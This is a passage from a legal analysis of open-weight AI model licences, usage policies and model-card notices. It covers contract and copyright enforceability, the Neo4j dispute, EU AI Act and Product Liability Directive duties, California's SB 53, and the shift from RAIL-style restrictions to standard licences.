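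If someone ticked the box and then skipped the assessment, the developer could sue for breach of contract. It could not normally treat the continued use as copyright infringement, because the Apache 2.0 permission would still be in force.

### Do permissive licences override usage policies?

Chae and colleagues argue that widely used open-source licences conflict with acceptable use policies and often override them. For Apache 2.0, they rely on the broad grant in section 2, the list of redistribution conditions in section 4 (which they consider exhaustive) and a rule in section 9 that users need not accept the licence. They conclude that the licence leaves "no doctrinal room" for limits on use.

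Section 9 of Apache 2.0 contains no such rule. It lets someone who redistributes the work offer support, a warranty or an indemnity, free or for a fee. They must do so on their own responsibility and protect the other contributors from any resulting claims. Chae and colleagues may have been thinking of version 3 of the GNU GPL, whose section 9 does say that people need not accept the licence to receive or run a copy. The mistake weakens their argument only a little, because no section of Apache 2.0 requires a click or a signature.

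Their argument from sections 2 and 4 is sound against a policy meant to narrow the licence from outside, but it does not show that the licence would override a separate contract. Apache 2.0 has no clause that makes it the entire agreement between the parties, and sections 7 and 8 both allow for other arrangements "agreed to in writing". If the insurer signed a contract promising a developer that it would test the model every month, the Apache licence would not release it from that promise.

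Chae and colleagues also get *Specht* nearly backwards when they describe it as "denying the enforceability of clickwrap". The court refused to enforce terms that nobody had to click to accept, and it did not question the users' agreement to the browser licence, which they had accepted by clicking. A developer who relied on this description might abandon the kind of notice most likely to bind users.

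The paper gives better reasons to doubt that these policies bind anyone, and they hold even if no licence overrides a policy. US courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, many model cards never mention a policy, and developers usually can't detect violations.

### Neo4j's addition to a standard licence

In May 2018 the company Neo4j, which owned the copyright in its database software, added a restriction to the licence itself. It released a version under the AGPLv3, a licence in the GPL family, with an addition known as the Commons Clause. In a long dispute over the software, the Northern District of California (2021), a federal trial court, found that the new terms barred non-paying users from reselling it commercially and from selling certain support services.

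Section 7 of the AGPLv3 lets anyone who receives a program with a "further restriction" remove that restriction. John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j partner, relied on this section to remove the Commons Clause from Neo4j's license, and his side then promoted the result as free and open source.

The trial court decided that Suhy had no right to remove the clause. In a passage quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, it reasoned that the AGPLv3 stops licensees, but not the copyright owner, from adding restrictions, and that the owner may license its software "under terms of its choosing". The court issued a preliminary injunction, which barred Suhy and his companies from making certain statements about the software while the case continued.

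The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2022 and agreed that section 7 covers only restrictions added by a licensee. *OSI Neo4j PureThink* (2022) notes that the decision is unpublished and generally sets no precedent.

Kühn (2022), in *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, objected that appeals courts defer heavily to trial courts on preliminary injunctions, so the decision did not settle the main question. Kühn, who helped write the AGPLv3, also recalled that the drafters designed section 7 for exactly this situation, where the original owner adds the restriction.

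A second appeal raised the question more directly in the Ninth Circuit. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) argues that because Neo4j included the full text of the AGPLv3 in its licence, it had to accept the right of removal the AGPLv3 contains. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the AGPLv3, announced its own brief in March 2025, while the appeal was pending.

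A final win for Suhy would not directly help someone who received a model under "Apache 2.0 plus a usage policy", because Apache 2.0 and MIT have no clause that lets users remove added restrictions. The trial court's reasoning, which allows an owner to add its own limits to a standard licence, would favour the developer and counts against the view that a standard licence always overrides a usage policy.

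But Neo4j put its restriction in the licence file, where anyone who read the licence would see it. A court would find it much harder to treat a model card or a separate policy as part of an unmodified Apache licence. A developer who put a restriction in the licence file, as Neo4j did, would no longer be offering the model under a permissive licence.

### Differences in European law

*Specht* and *Nguyen* applied the law of California and New York. German and French law, by contrast, do not generally require an exchange before a promise becomes binding, so it would matter less there that the developer had already given the model away. The developer would still have to prove that the user had agreed.

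European law can also protect consumers more strongly. Under the German Civil Code, a company's standard terms become part of a contract with a consumer only if the company points them out and gives the consumer a reasonable chance to read them, and the consumer agrees to them. The rules are looser between businesses. EU law also frees consumers from unfair standard terms, even ones they clicked to accept.

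Clicking to accept terms can still bind a user in Europe. In *El Majdoub* (2015), a dispute over a car sale between two businesses, the EU's Court of Justice held that clicking could meet the formal requirements for a clause choosing which court would hear disputes, provided the buyer could save and print the terms first. A request in a model card probably wouldn't bind the user in Europe either, because the user has not agreed to it.

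### Likely results by type of notice

| Type of notice | What would make it binding | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Request or warning in a model card | A separate promise by the deployer, such as a signed contract that refers to the card | Not binding |
| Request in an Apache NOTICE file | A separate promise, since section 4(d) stops the file from changing the licence | Not binding |
| The gpt-oss usage policy | Proof that the user knew about the policy and accepted it | Doubtful as a contract, and the law applies anyway |
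| Policy posted only on the developer's website | Clear notice before download and an act that shows agreement | Not binding on most users, but arguable against a business that knew the terms |
| Form accepted before download | Terms displayed clearly, and a click to accept them | Probably binds the person who clicked, but not people who get a copy elsewhere |
| Restriction added to the licence file | Clear wording that makes permission depend on it | Probably binding, but the licence is no longer permissive |

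## What legal weight can a notice have if it is not a binding term?

A notice that nobody agreed to can still affect who has legal duties and who pays for harm. Under the EU's AI Act, a company's description of its system helps determine whether the strictest rules apply, and to whom. In a lawsuit, a warning may help a developer show that it took care, or help an injured person show that the deployer knew about a danger.

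### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates both models and AI systems, the products people build from them. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, and most of these duties fall on the system's provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the provider is whoever develops a system and sells it, or puts it into service, under its own name. A company that builds a service from a downloaded model for its own use can therefore be both the provider and the deployer of that service.

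A system's classification depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. This description affects the classification whether or not any customer accepts it. The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour may cause. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider such misuse when they manage risks.

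A provider can't escape the high-risk rules with one sentence in its terms of service. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) says that "merely asserting" an exclusion is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. The guidelines would not bind courts even in final form.

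TII's Falcon-40B page advertises unrestricted commercial use but lists production use without a risk assessment as out of scope. Falcon-40B is a model, so the draft does not apply to it directly. But a company that sold a finished assistant with two similar statements would struggle to rely on the one about risk assessment.

### Changing the purpose of someone else's system

Under the amended *Article 25*, as published by the European Commission, a deployer takes over a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that bought an assistant for drafting emails and used it to rank job applicants would meet the third condition.

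The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but normally has to help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendments, the article has specified that this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing where relevant.

The original provider does not have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A notice can therefore have a legal effect without being part of any contract. This rule does not stop the deployer from changing the purpose, but the deployer then has to meet the provider's duties without the original provider's help.

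Most notices in model cards would not have this effect. Microsoft warns in the Phi-4 card that the model may be unsuitable for decisions about jobs without further assessment, which leaves that use open to a deployer who does the assessment. EleutherAI's statement that Pythia is not intended for deployment is closer to an exclusion but does not mention high-risk systems. More fundamentally, these rules concern the provider of an earlier AI system, and a developer who released only weights has usually not provided one.

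Article 25(4) does apply to model developers. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to specify, in a written agreement, the information and assistance the provider needs. It exempts tools and components released to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models. Under a literal reading, a deployer that used Gemma 4 in a high-risk system would need a written agreement with Google, even though anyone can download the model without contacting the company. The Apache licence is in writing, but Google does not promise that information or assistance in it.

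The think tank CERRE observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles defined in the Act. One example is an open-weight model that has passed through a fine-tuner, a compressor and a host.

### What developers have to tell people who build on a model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

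Some of the models with the firmest notices fall below that threshold. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × weights × training tokens. Pythia-12B has about 12 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^22, roughly a fifth of the threshold. MPT-30B was trained on about a trillion tokens, which gives 1.8 × 10^23, above the threshold.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a company the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's indicative threshold for that is a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model on 10 million tokens, when it was originally trained on 300 billion, takes about one thirty-thousandth of the original computation.

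The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that plan to build it into their systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the required contents, which include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can go into, its licence and "the acceptable use policies applicable".

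A deployer that received documentation listing an acceptable use policy (AUP) would find it hard to deny knowing about the policy, even though listing it there does not make it binding.

Article 53 exempts providers of many permissively licensed models from preparing this documentation. The exemption applies if the licence is free and open-source and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. These providers also do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

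The exemption depends partly on publishing safety information. In paragraph 92 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "information on model usage" to include at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. A developer that did not publish a model's limitations, in the model card or elsewhere, could therefore lose the exemption. The list does not mention AUPs, so Alibaba could qualify for a Qwen model without linking to its usage policy.

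The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate one. The developer must then provide the full documentation, including any applicable AUP. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. If a Qwen model fell into this category, Alibaba would have to include any applicable policy in the documentation it gives to companies building on the model.

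### Which licence restrictions cost a developer the exemption?

In paragraph 83 of the same guidelines, the Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistributing the model or its parts
- a requirement for an extra licence once a service exceeds a certain number of users
- a requirement for separate commercial licences for particular uses

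A licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but the European Commission accepts, in paragraph 84, "specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict usage" where the use would pose a "significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights". The restrictions must be "proportionate to the risks being mitigated" and based on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

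A ban on using a model to develop biological weapons would probably pass this test, but a ban on all use by insurers would probably fail, because uses such as explaining a policy to a customer are not dangerous enough to justify it. A broad ban on medical advice is harder to judge, because some of that advice could kill someone and much of it is harmless.

Paragraph 84 is in tension with paragraph 80, in which the Commission writes that a licence should restrict use only through terms about attribution and onward distribution. Paragraph 84 probably prevails because it is more specific, but the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. A licence with a narrow weapons ban could therefore count as open source under the AI Act but not under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

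A request in a model card shouldn't affect the exemption, because the developer is not using copyright to restrict anyone. An access form could affect it. The Commission accepts checks on users' identities as a security measure if they don't discriminate unfairly, but it treats a demand for personal data like a demand for payment unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. A developer that asked for email addresses to send marketing could lose the exemption.

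### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU's amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They delayed the main high-risk duties but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
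| Commission's power to fine their providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Same duties for models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems for sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | None | 2 December 2026 |

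The new bans also give some weight to use restrictions. They cover systems intended to make such material, and systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly make it. Recital 12 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lists "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards, alongside filters and refusal training. However, the safeguards must prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely, even allowing for foreseeable misuse, and a prohibition in a usage policy would rarely achieve that alone. The bans mainly concern image, video and audio generators, but they could affect a language model that can also produce pictures.

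### Warnings and negligence

The AI Act mostly sets duties that regulators enforce. Someone who wants compensation usually has to rely on liability law, which in the EU is still largely national. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for common rules on fault-based liability for AI.

To succeed in negligence, an injured person generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A warning can help the developer's defence if deployers would otherwise have missed the danger it described. A specific warning, such as Microsoft's statement that it had not tested Phi-2 in any production application, is better evidence of care than a general one.

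The same warning can count against the deployer. Suppose the insurer's engineers read in the model card that the model needs supervision, but connected it to customers without any. If the model then encouraged a suicidal customer to harm himself, his family could use the card to show that the insurer knew of the risk. Even if nobody at the insurer had read the card, the family could argue that a careful company would have read it.

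A warning may also hurt the developer, because it shows that the developer foresaw the danger. In US product liability law, the influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts* takes the position that a warning does not replace a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. An injured person might argue that a developer who warned about dangerous knowledge should have filtered it out of the training data. The developer could answer that filtering doesn't work well for that subject, or that the deployer's decision to ignore the warning was the real cause. The second answer would be weaker if the developer could have predicted that decision.

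The disclaimers in Apache 2.0 and MIT do not prevent such a claim by the insurer's customers, who never accepted them. If a customer's family won €200,000 from the insurer, section 8 of Apache 2.0 might stop the insurer from recovering the money from the developer. The family could still sue the developer directly, although they would have to prove their case.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

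The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older ones. Under the revised rules, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive treats software as a product and names AI systems as an example, though it is less clear whether weights alone count as software.

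A safety notice can matter because courts must consider a product's presentation and instructions when they decide whether it is defective. But under the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A contract can't exclude liability to the injured person.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. The family of the insurer's suicidal customer might therefore have a claim. The directive excludes purely financial loss, so a customer who lost money because the service misdescribed a policy would have no claim under it.

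Free and open-source software is outside the directive if its maker developed or supplied it outside a commercial activity. Posting software in an open repository does not by itself count as commercial supply, and the exclusion normally covers non-profit organisations. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for defects in the software, even though the original maker is not.

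It is uncertain how this applies to a company that gives away a model partly to attract customers to its paid services. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a free model can still qualify for the AI Act exemption if optional paid services are offered alongside it. But the guidelines cover only the AI Act and specifically exclude liability law, so a developer can't assume that a model exempt from documentation duties is also outside the Product Liability Directive.

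### California's SB 53 and the courts

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new one. The report, which can be a model card, must include the model's intended uses and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use. The law covers open-weight releases because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

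Chae and colleagues note that SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Training Pythia-12B took less than one four-thousandth of SB 53's threshold. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to publish a compliant report. SB 53 does not make the published restrictions binding on users or require a developer with no restrictions to create any.

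As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the legal effect of a safety notice on an open-weight model. A case about a hosted chatbot is limited evidence of how US courts might treat model developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product liability claims over her son's suicide. It also let her pursue Google as a component maker, because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in building its model into the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling. A developer who posts weights and never deals with the deployer has a much better argument than Google did that it took no part in building the product.

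### A firm that screens job applicants with Pythia-12B

Suppose a firm in the EU receives 5,000 job applications. It fine-tunes Pythia-12B on its old hiring records and uses the resulting model to score the CVs. Recruiters read only the 500 with the highest scores.

The firm could argue that it respects EleutherAI's notice, because the tool never talks to applicants and EleutherAI allows people to fine-tune the model for deployment. Skipping the risk and bias assessment that EleutherAI requests would not breach Apache 2.0.

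The firm's tool is high-risk under the AI Act, whatever EleutherAI intended, because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that having recruiters make the final choice does not by itself change this. The firm is the provider because it developed the tool and put it into service for its own use, even if it did not change anyone else's intended purpose under Article 25.

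From 2 December 2027, the law will require the firm to do most of what EleutherAI requested, and more. As a provider, it must manage risks, check its data for bias, test accuracy, document the system and, before using it, assess whether it complies. Old hiring records are a likely source of bias because they can reflect past recruiters' preferences.

The firm also has duties as a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. According to *Deployer obligations*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR, applicants significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main reasons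 for the decision.

EleutherAI owes the firm almost nothing under the Act. Pythia-12B falls below the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, so the documentation duties probably don't apply. The open-source exception in Article 25 should also exempt EleutherAI from making a written agreement. The firm has to work with the published model card, the training data and its own tests.

The allocation would change if the firm obtained the tool in another way.

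| How the firm gets the tool | Who is the provider of the high-risk system? | Help owed by the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Builds it from Pythia-12B | The firm | Probably none |
| Builds it from a general-purpose model such as Gemma 4 | The firm | Help specified in a written agreement, even if the model is open source |
| Repurposes an email assistant whose seller clearly excluded high-risk use | The firm | No duty to cooperate as the original provider |
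| Repurposes an email assistant whose seller did not exclude high-risk use | The firm | Documentation, known limitations and necessary access |
| Uses an assistant advertised for any office task, including hiring | The seller, under the Commission's draft | A provider's full duties |

Applicants still have legal protection during the delay to 2027. EU data protection law already restricts important decisions that a machine makes alone, and here 4,500 applicants would be rejected without a person reading their CVs. Under equality law, if a rejected applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the firm generally has to prove that it did not discriminate. EleutherAI's request for a bias assessment would then be evidence against a firm that had not done one.

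A rejected applicant would have little chance of recovering money from EleutherAI. The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination alone, and EleutherAI is a non-profit that gave the model away. If the applicant sued for negligence, EleutherAI could respond that it had warned against deploying the model as released and had asked anyone who adapted it to check for bias. The applicant's best claim is against the firm, because the firm chose the hiring records, set the cut-off at 500 and decided to use the scores.

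## How do licence-based use restrictions work, and why have some developers given them up?

A licence-based use restriction lets people use a model only if they avoid certain uses, and it usually obliges them to impose the same limits on anyone they pass the model to. DeepSeek, Google and Meta have each released models on such terms and later released others under MIT or Apache 2.0. DeepSeek and Google explained the change by saying that developers find standard licences easier to understand. Both probably also wanted to keep up with rivals whose models carried fewer conditions. The restrictions were also of limited value, because they were hard to enforce and US copyright law may not protect model weights.

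### The main restrictive licences

The oldest family of these licences is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 2018. BigScience, an international research project, applied it to a large language model in 2022 with the release of BLOOM, which is multilingual and has 176 billion weights. BLOOM's licence gives broad rights to copy, change and share the model, but an attachment forbids thirteen kinds of use, including breaking the law, spreading verifiably false information to harm others, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime.

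Anyone who shares BLOOM or a derivative has to include the same restrictions in their agreement with the next recipient. If everyone complies with this flow-down clause, a chain of agreements connects BigScience to the last user.

Google used a very similar clause for Gemma models before Gemma 4. Under section 3.1 of the March 2025 terms, Google required anyone who distributed a model to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreements, tell recipients about the restrictions and give them a copy of Google's terms. Section 3.2 banned unlawful uses and any use listed in a separate Prohibited Use Policy.

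Google also defined distribution to include offering Gemma's functions through a website. If the insurer in the earlier examples had built its chat service on Gemma 3, it would therefore have had to include Google's restrictions in its customers' terms, which Apache 2.0 does not require.

Google's restrictions could apply even to models that contain none of Gemma's weights. They cover any "Model Derivative", which includes any model that someone trains on Gemma's answers to make it perform like Gemma. If a company generated 50,000 answers with Gemma 3 and trained Pythia-12B to imitate them, the restrictions would cover the new version of Pythia.

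Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) incorporates an acceptable use policy (AUP) and adds several commercial terms. Distributors must include a copy of the agreement and display "Built with Llama". If they use Llama or its output to improve another model and then distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". A company that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. A company that passes the limit later keeps its rights.

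The licence DeepSeek introduced in October 2023 followed the RAIL pattern, with a list of restrictions in an attachment and a flow-down clause. The table compares the four sets of terms. Its last row draws partly on a comparison by Chae and colleagues, who examined the newer Llama 4 policy.

| | BLOOM | Llama | Gemma before version 4 | DeepSeek's earlier licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the list | Attached to the licence | On Meta's website | On Google's website | Attached to the licence |
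| Duty when passing the model on | Impose the restrictions in one's own agreement | Include a copy of Meta's agreement | Both | Impose the restrictions in one's own agreement |
| Developer's response to a breach | Restrict use | Terminate the licence | Restrict use or terminate the licence | Restrict use |
| Examples of less common bans | Medical advice, predicting crime | Hiding known dangers from end users | Sexually explicit content | All military use |

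Llama's ban on hiding known dangers is the closest of these terms to a safety notice. For example, a deployer that discovers its service gives wrong answers about medicines must tell users. But the duty covers only known dangers, so a deployer that never tests its service has little to disclose. None of the four licences requires a risk assessment.

### Termination and later changes to the list

A user who breaks Google's or Meta's terms keeps permission to use the model until the company terminates the agreement. The user must then delete the model. Google's termination clause expressly covers derivatives, so a business that had fine-tuned Gemma would lose that work too. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to restrict a copy on someone else's computer.

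A list of prohibited uses attached to a licence is distributed with it, but a developer can edit a list on its website at any time. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) both give a web address for "the most recent copy". Neither the Llama 3.2 licence nor the Gemma terms make clear whether a new version binds someone who downloaded the model under an old one.

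Section 4.8 of the Gemma agreement favours the older list, because it limits the agreement to the terms the parties had agreed "as of the date of acceptance". Google could reply that using the model counts as acceptance, so a deployer accepts the current list with each new use. A deployer can at least save a dated copy of the list when it downloads the model.

### How many models carry restrictions?

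RAILs spread quickly after Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, adopted one in 2022. McDuff and colleagues counted model repositories on Hugging Face that declared a licence:

| Date | Repositories under a RAIL | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

In January 2024, 3,566 repositories carried the Llama 2 licence. Together with those under Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), they made up 26% of the 174,163 licensed repositories. Only Apache 2.0, at 38%, was more common than the RAILs alone. Many of the RAIL repositories were versions of Stable Diffusion, so the figures are less informative about language models. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licences by downloads rather than by number of repositories, the RAILs came fourth.

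In the same team's 2025 study, 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models forbade certain uses, less than half the share in January 2024. The number of such models had grown by roughly three quarters over the same period, to about 79,000. The two studies may have grouped licences differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall in the share.

Restrictions remained fairly common among popular models. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the 500 most-downloaded models had custom licences with use restrictions, and that Google's separate policy for Gemma applied to another 3.4%.

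### When is a breach also copyright infringement?

A developer has much stronger remedies if breaking its licence infringes copyright. It can ask a court to stop the infringer, even if the infringer never agreed to the licence. In a contract claim it can normally sue only the other party to the contract, and it usually has to prove a loss, which is difficult for a company that gave the model away.

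The leading US case on free licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source project that made software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the project's files into a commercial product but left out the authors' names, copyright notices and other information that the licence required. The trial court saw this as a possible breach of contract and refused to order the company to stop.

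The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and under California law those words normally create a condition. Someone who copied the files without meeting the condition therefore had no permission and could be infringing copyright. The court added that a developer who charges nothing can still have an economic interest in the terms, since attribution can bring a project users and contributors.

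Supporters of use restrictions can argue that a ban on fraud or medical advice is also a condition. But Jacobsen's terms governed how people copied and distributed the files, whereas these bans govern what people do with a model they already have. The Ninth Circuit considered a restriction on use in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010).

Blizzard's terms for the online game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play on a person's behalf. The court held that players who used one broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because using a bot did not violate any of the owner's rights under copyright, such as the right to copy or adapt the game. The court reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by banning it in the licence.

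This matters for Llama and Gemma because Meta and Google both chose California courts for disputes, and federal courts there follow the Ninth Circuit. Google's wording fits the same distinction. Section 3.1 allows distribution "if you meet all of the following conditions", but section 3.2 only lists things users "must not" do. Someone who published a derivative without the restrictions might therefore infringe copyright, while a fraudster who used the model to write false insurance claims might only break a contract.

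Google could try to close this gap by terminating the fraudster's agreement, though it would first have to find them. It could then argue that any further copying lacked permission, including the copying that happens whenever a computer loads the weights into memory.

### Does copyright protect model weights?

All of this assumes that the developer owns a copyright in the weights. But Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (*Indiana Law Journal*, 2025) that weights are largely uncopyrightable, which leaves it unclear whether a developer has anything to license.

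US copyright law protects only works with a human author. Developers choose the training data, the model's design and the settings, but software adjusts the weights automatically. Nobody at OpenAI chose any of the 117 billion weights in gpt-oss-120b. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a work cannot be registered if its only author is a machine, although that case concerned a picture.

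A developer could answer that its choices shape the weights, much as a photographer's choice of lens and lighting shapes a photograph. The comparison is imperfect, because a photographer can usually foresee roughly what the photograph will look like, while no engineer can foresee the value of a particular weight. No US court has settled the question.

The files around the weights are easier to protect. People write the documentation and often the code that runs the model, so a licence for the whole package covers some material that copyright clearly protects. But a deployer can usually run the weights with someone else's software instead of the developer's code.

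Other legal systems may give developers more protection. British law protects some computer-generated works without a human author, and EU law has a separate right for databases that required substantial investment. It is uncertain whether either covers model weights. Meta allowed for such doubts in the Llama 3.2 licence by granting permission under its "intellectual property or other rights", not just its copyright.

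### What remains without copyright

Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contract. Google and Meta both treat use of the model as acceptance of their terms, and Meta also offers an "I Accept" button, which is stronger evidence of agreement.

A contract becomes weaker with each transfer of the model. Suppose a fine-tuner accepts the Gemma terms, trains the model on medical texts and publishes the result without mentioning any restrictions. A clinic downloads it and uses it to advise patients in a way that Google prohibits. The outcome depends on whether copyright protects the weights:

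| | Copyright protects the weights | Only a contract applies |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuner | Probably infringed by distributing without the required terms | Broke its agreement with Google |
| The clinic | May infringe by copying the model without valid permission, even unknowingly | Probably owes Google nothing, because it never saw the terms |

Google tried to reach users like the clinic by defining Gemma as its listed models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". But a definition can't bind someone who never agreed to the contract. Even if Google sued the fine-tuner, it would struggle to show a loss of its own, because any harm from bad medical advice would fall on the patients.

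Henderson and Lemley also point out that federal copyright law can override a state-law contract claim if the claim is effectively a copyright claim. They expect this to threaten bans on building competing models more than bans on harmful uses. They add that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had not sued anyone for it.

In defence of use restrictions, McDuff and colleagues argue that licences can fill gaps while governments catch up, and that developers know the limits of their own models. A translation model that often gets words wrong may be fine for reading a menu but dangerous for a medical document, and a general law can hardly set a separate rule for each model. These are reasons a developer might want restrictions, but they do not make the restrictions enforceable.

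Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will be rare, so they rely on other pressures. They suggest making people acknowledge the rules before downloading, letting users report violations, giving well-documented models more visibility, and having hosts remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Such measures might influence a company that cares about its reputation, but probably not a fraudster with a private copy. The researchers admit that nobody knows whether these measures would work, and propose comparing rates of misuse across models with different levels of governance.

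Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to ban. They worry that private restrictions discourage honest research and competition, and give companies copyright-like control over material that copyright law doesn't protect. A law would also apply to the clinic no matter what it had downloaded or from whom.

### Vague and incompatible lists

A restriction can burden users who try to comply with it, whether or not it is enforceable. BLOOM's licence bans uses that have the effect of discriminating on the basis of legally protected characteristics. Age is such a characteristic in many countries, yet insurers there can lawfully charge older drivers more. An insurer that built a chatbot on BLOOM to quote those prices would need its lawyers to decide whether it was breaking the licence. DeepSeek's earlier licence restricted "inappropriate" content, which is even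 harder to define.

The restrictions also differ between licences. McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 types of restriction. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medicine or the military.

When people combine models, the restrictions in each model's licence apply. Someone who merged a derivative of BLOOM with one of DeepSeek's early models would have to observe BLOOM's limits on medical advice and DeepSeek's ban on military use. Combining either model with GPL software could be impossible, because the GPL does not let people add restrictions when they pass the software on.

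McDuff and colleagues want to solve this with a standard set of clauses. They designed a tool that would start with a set of required restrictions and let developers add others from a menu sorted by subject, such as health or privacy. The finished licence would display an icon for each subject. They also propose software that scans a project's components and reports which restrictions apply.

The researchers interviewed four people who had released prominent projects under restrictive licences, and their answers suggest that some developers would welcome the help. One said that licensing was "not our expertise", and another had avoided modifying an open-source licence because people would struggle to tell the versions apart. All four had chosen restrictions, though, so the interviews can't show why other developers decided against them.

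Standard clauses would make licences easier to read and combine, but they would make the bans less vague only if the wording were precise. They would not give developers copyright in their weights. Licences that used them would still break the Open Source Initiative's rule against banning fields of use. McDuff and colleagues nevertheless describe OpenRAILs, the branch of the family that includes BLOOM's licence, as "open" because they allow unlimited use, modification and distribution apart from the listed bans.

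### DeepSeek and Google move to standard licences

Developers began dropping restrictions well before 2026. TII replaced its custom licence for Falcon-40B with Apache 2.0 in 2023. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT licence. DeepSeek said in its Chinese-language announcement that it had introduced its own licence to suit large models, but that experience suggested a non-standard licence could be harder for developers to understand.

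DeepSeek also said that people could use R1's output to train other models. This permission probably helped DeepSeek attract developers, although the company did not give attracting developers as a reason for dropping the use restrictions.

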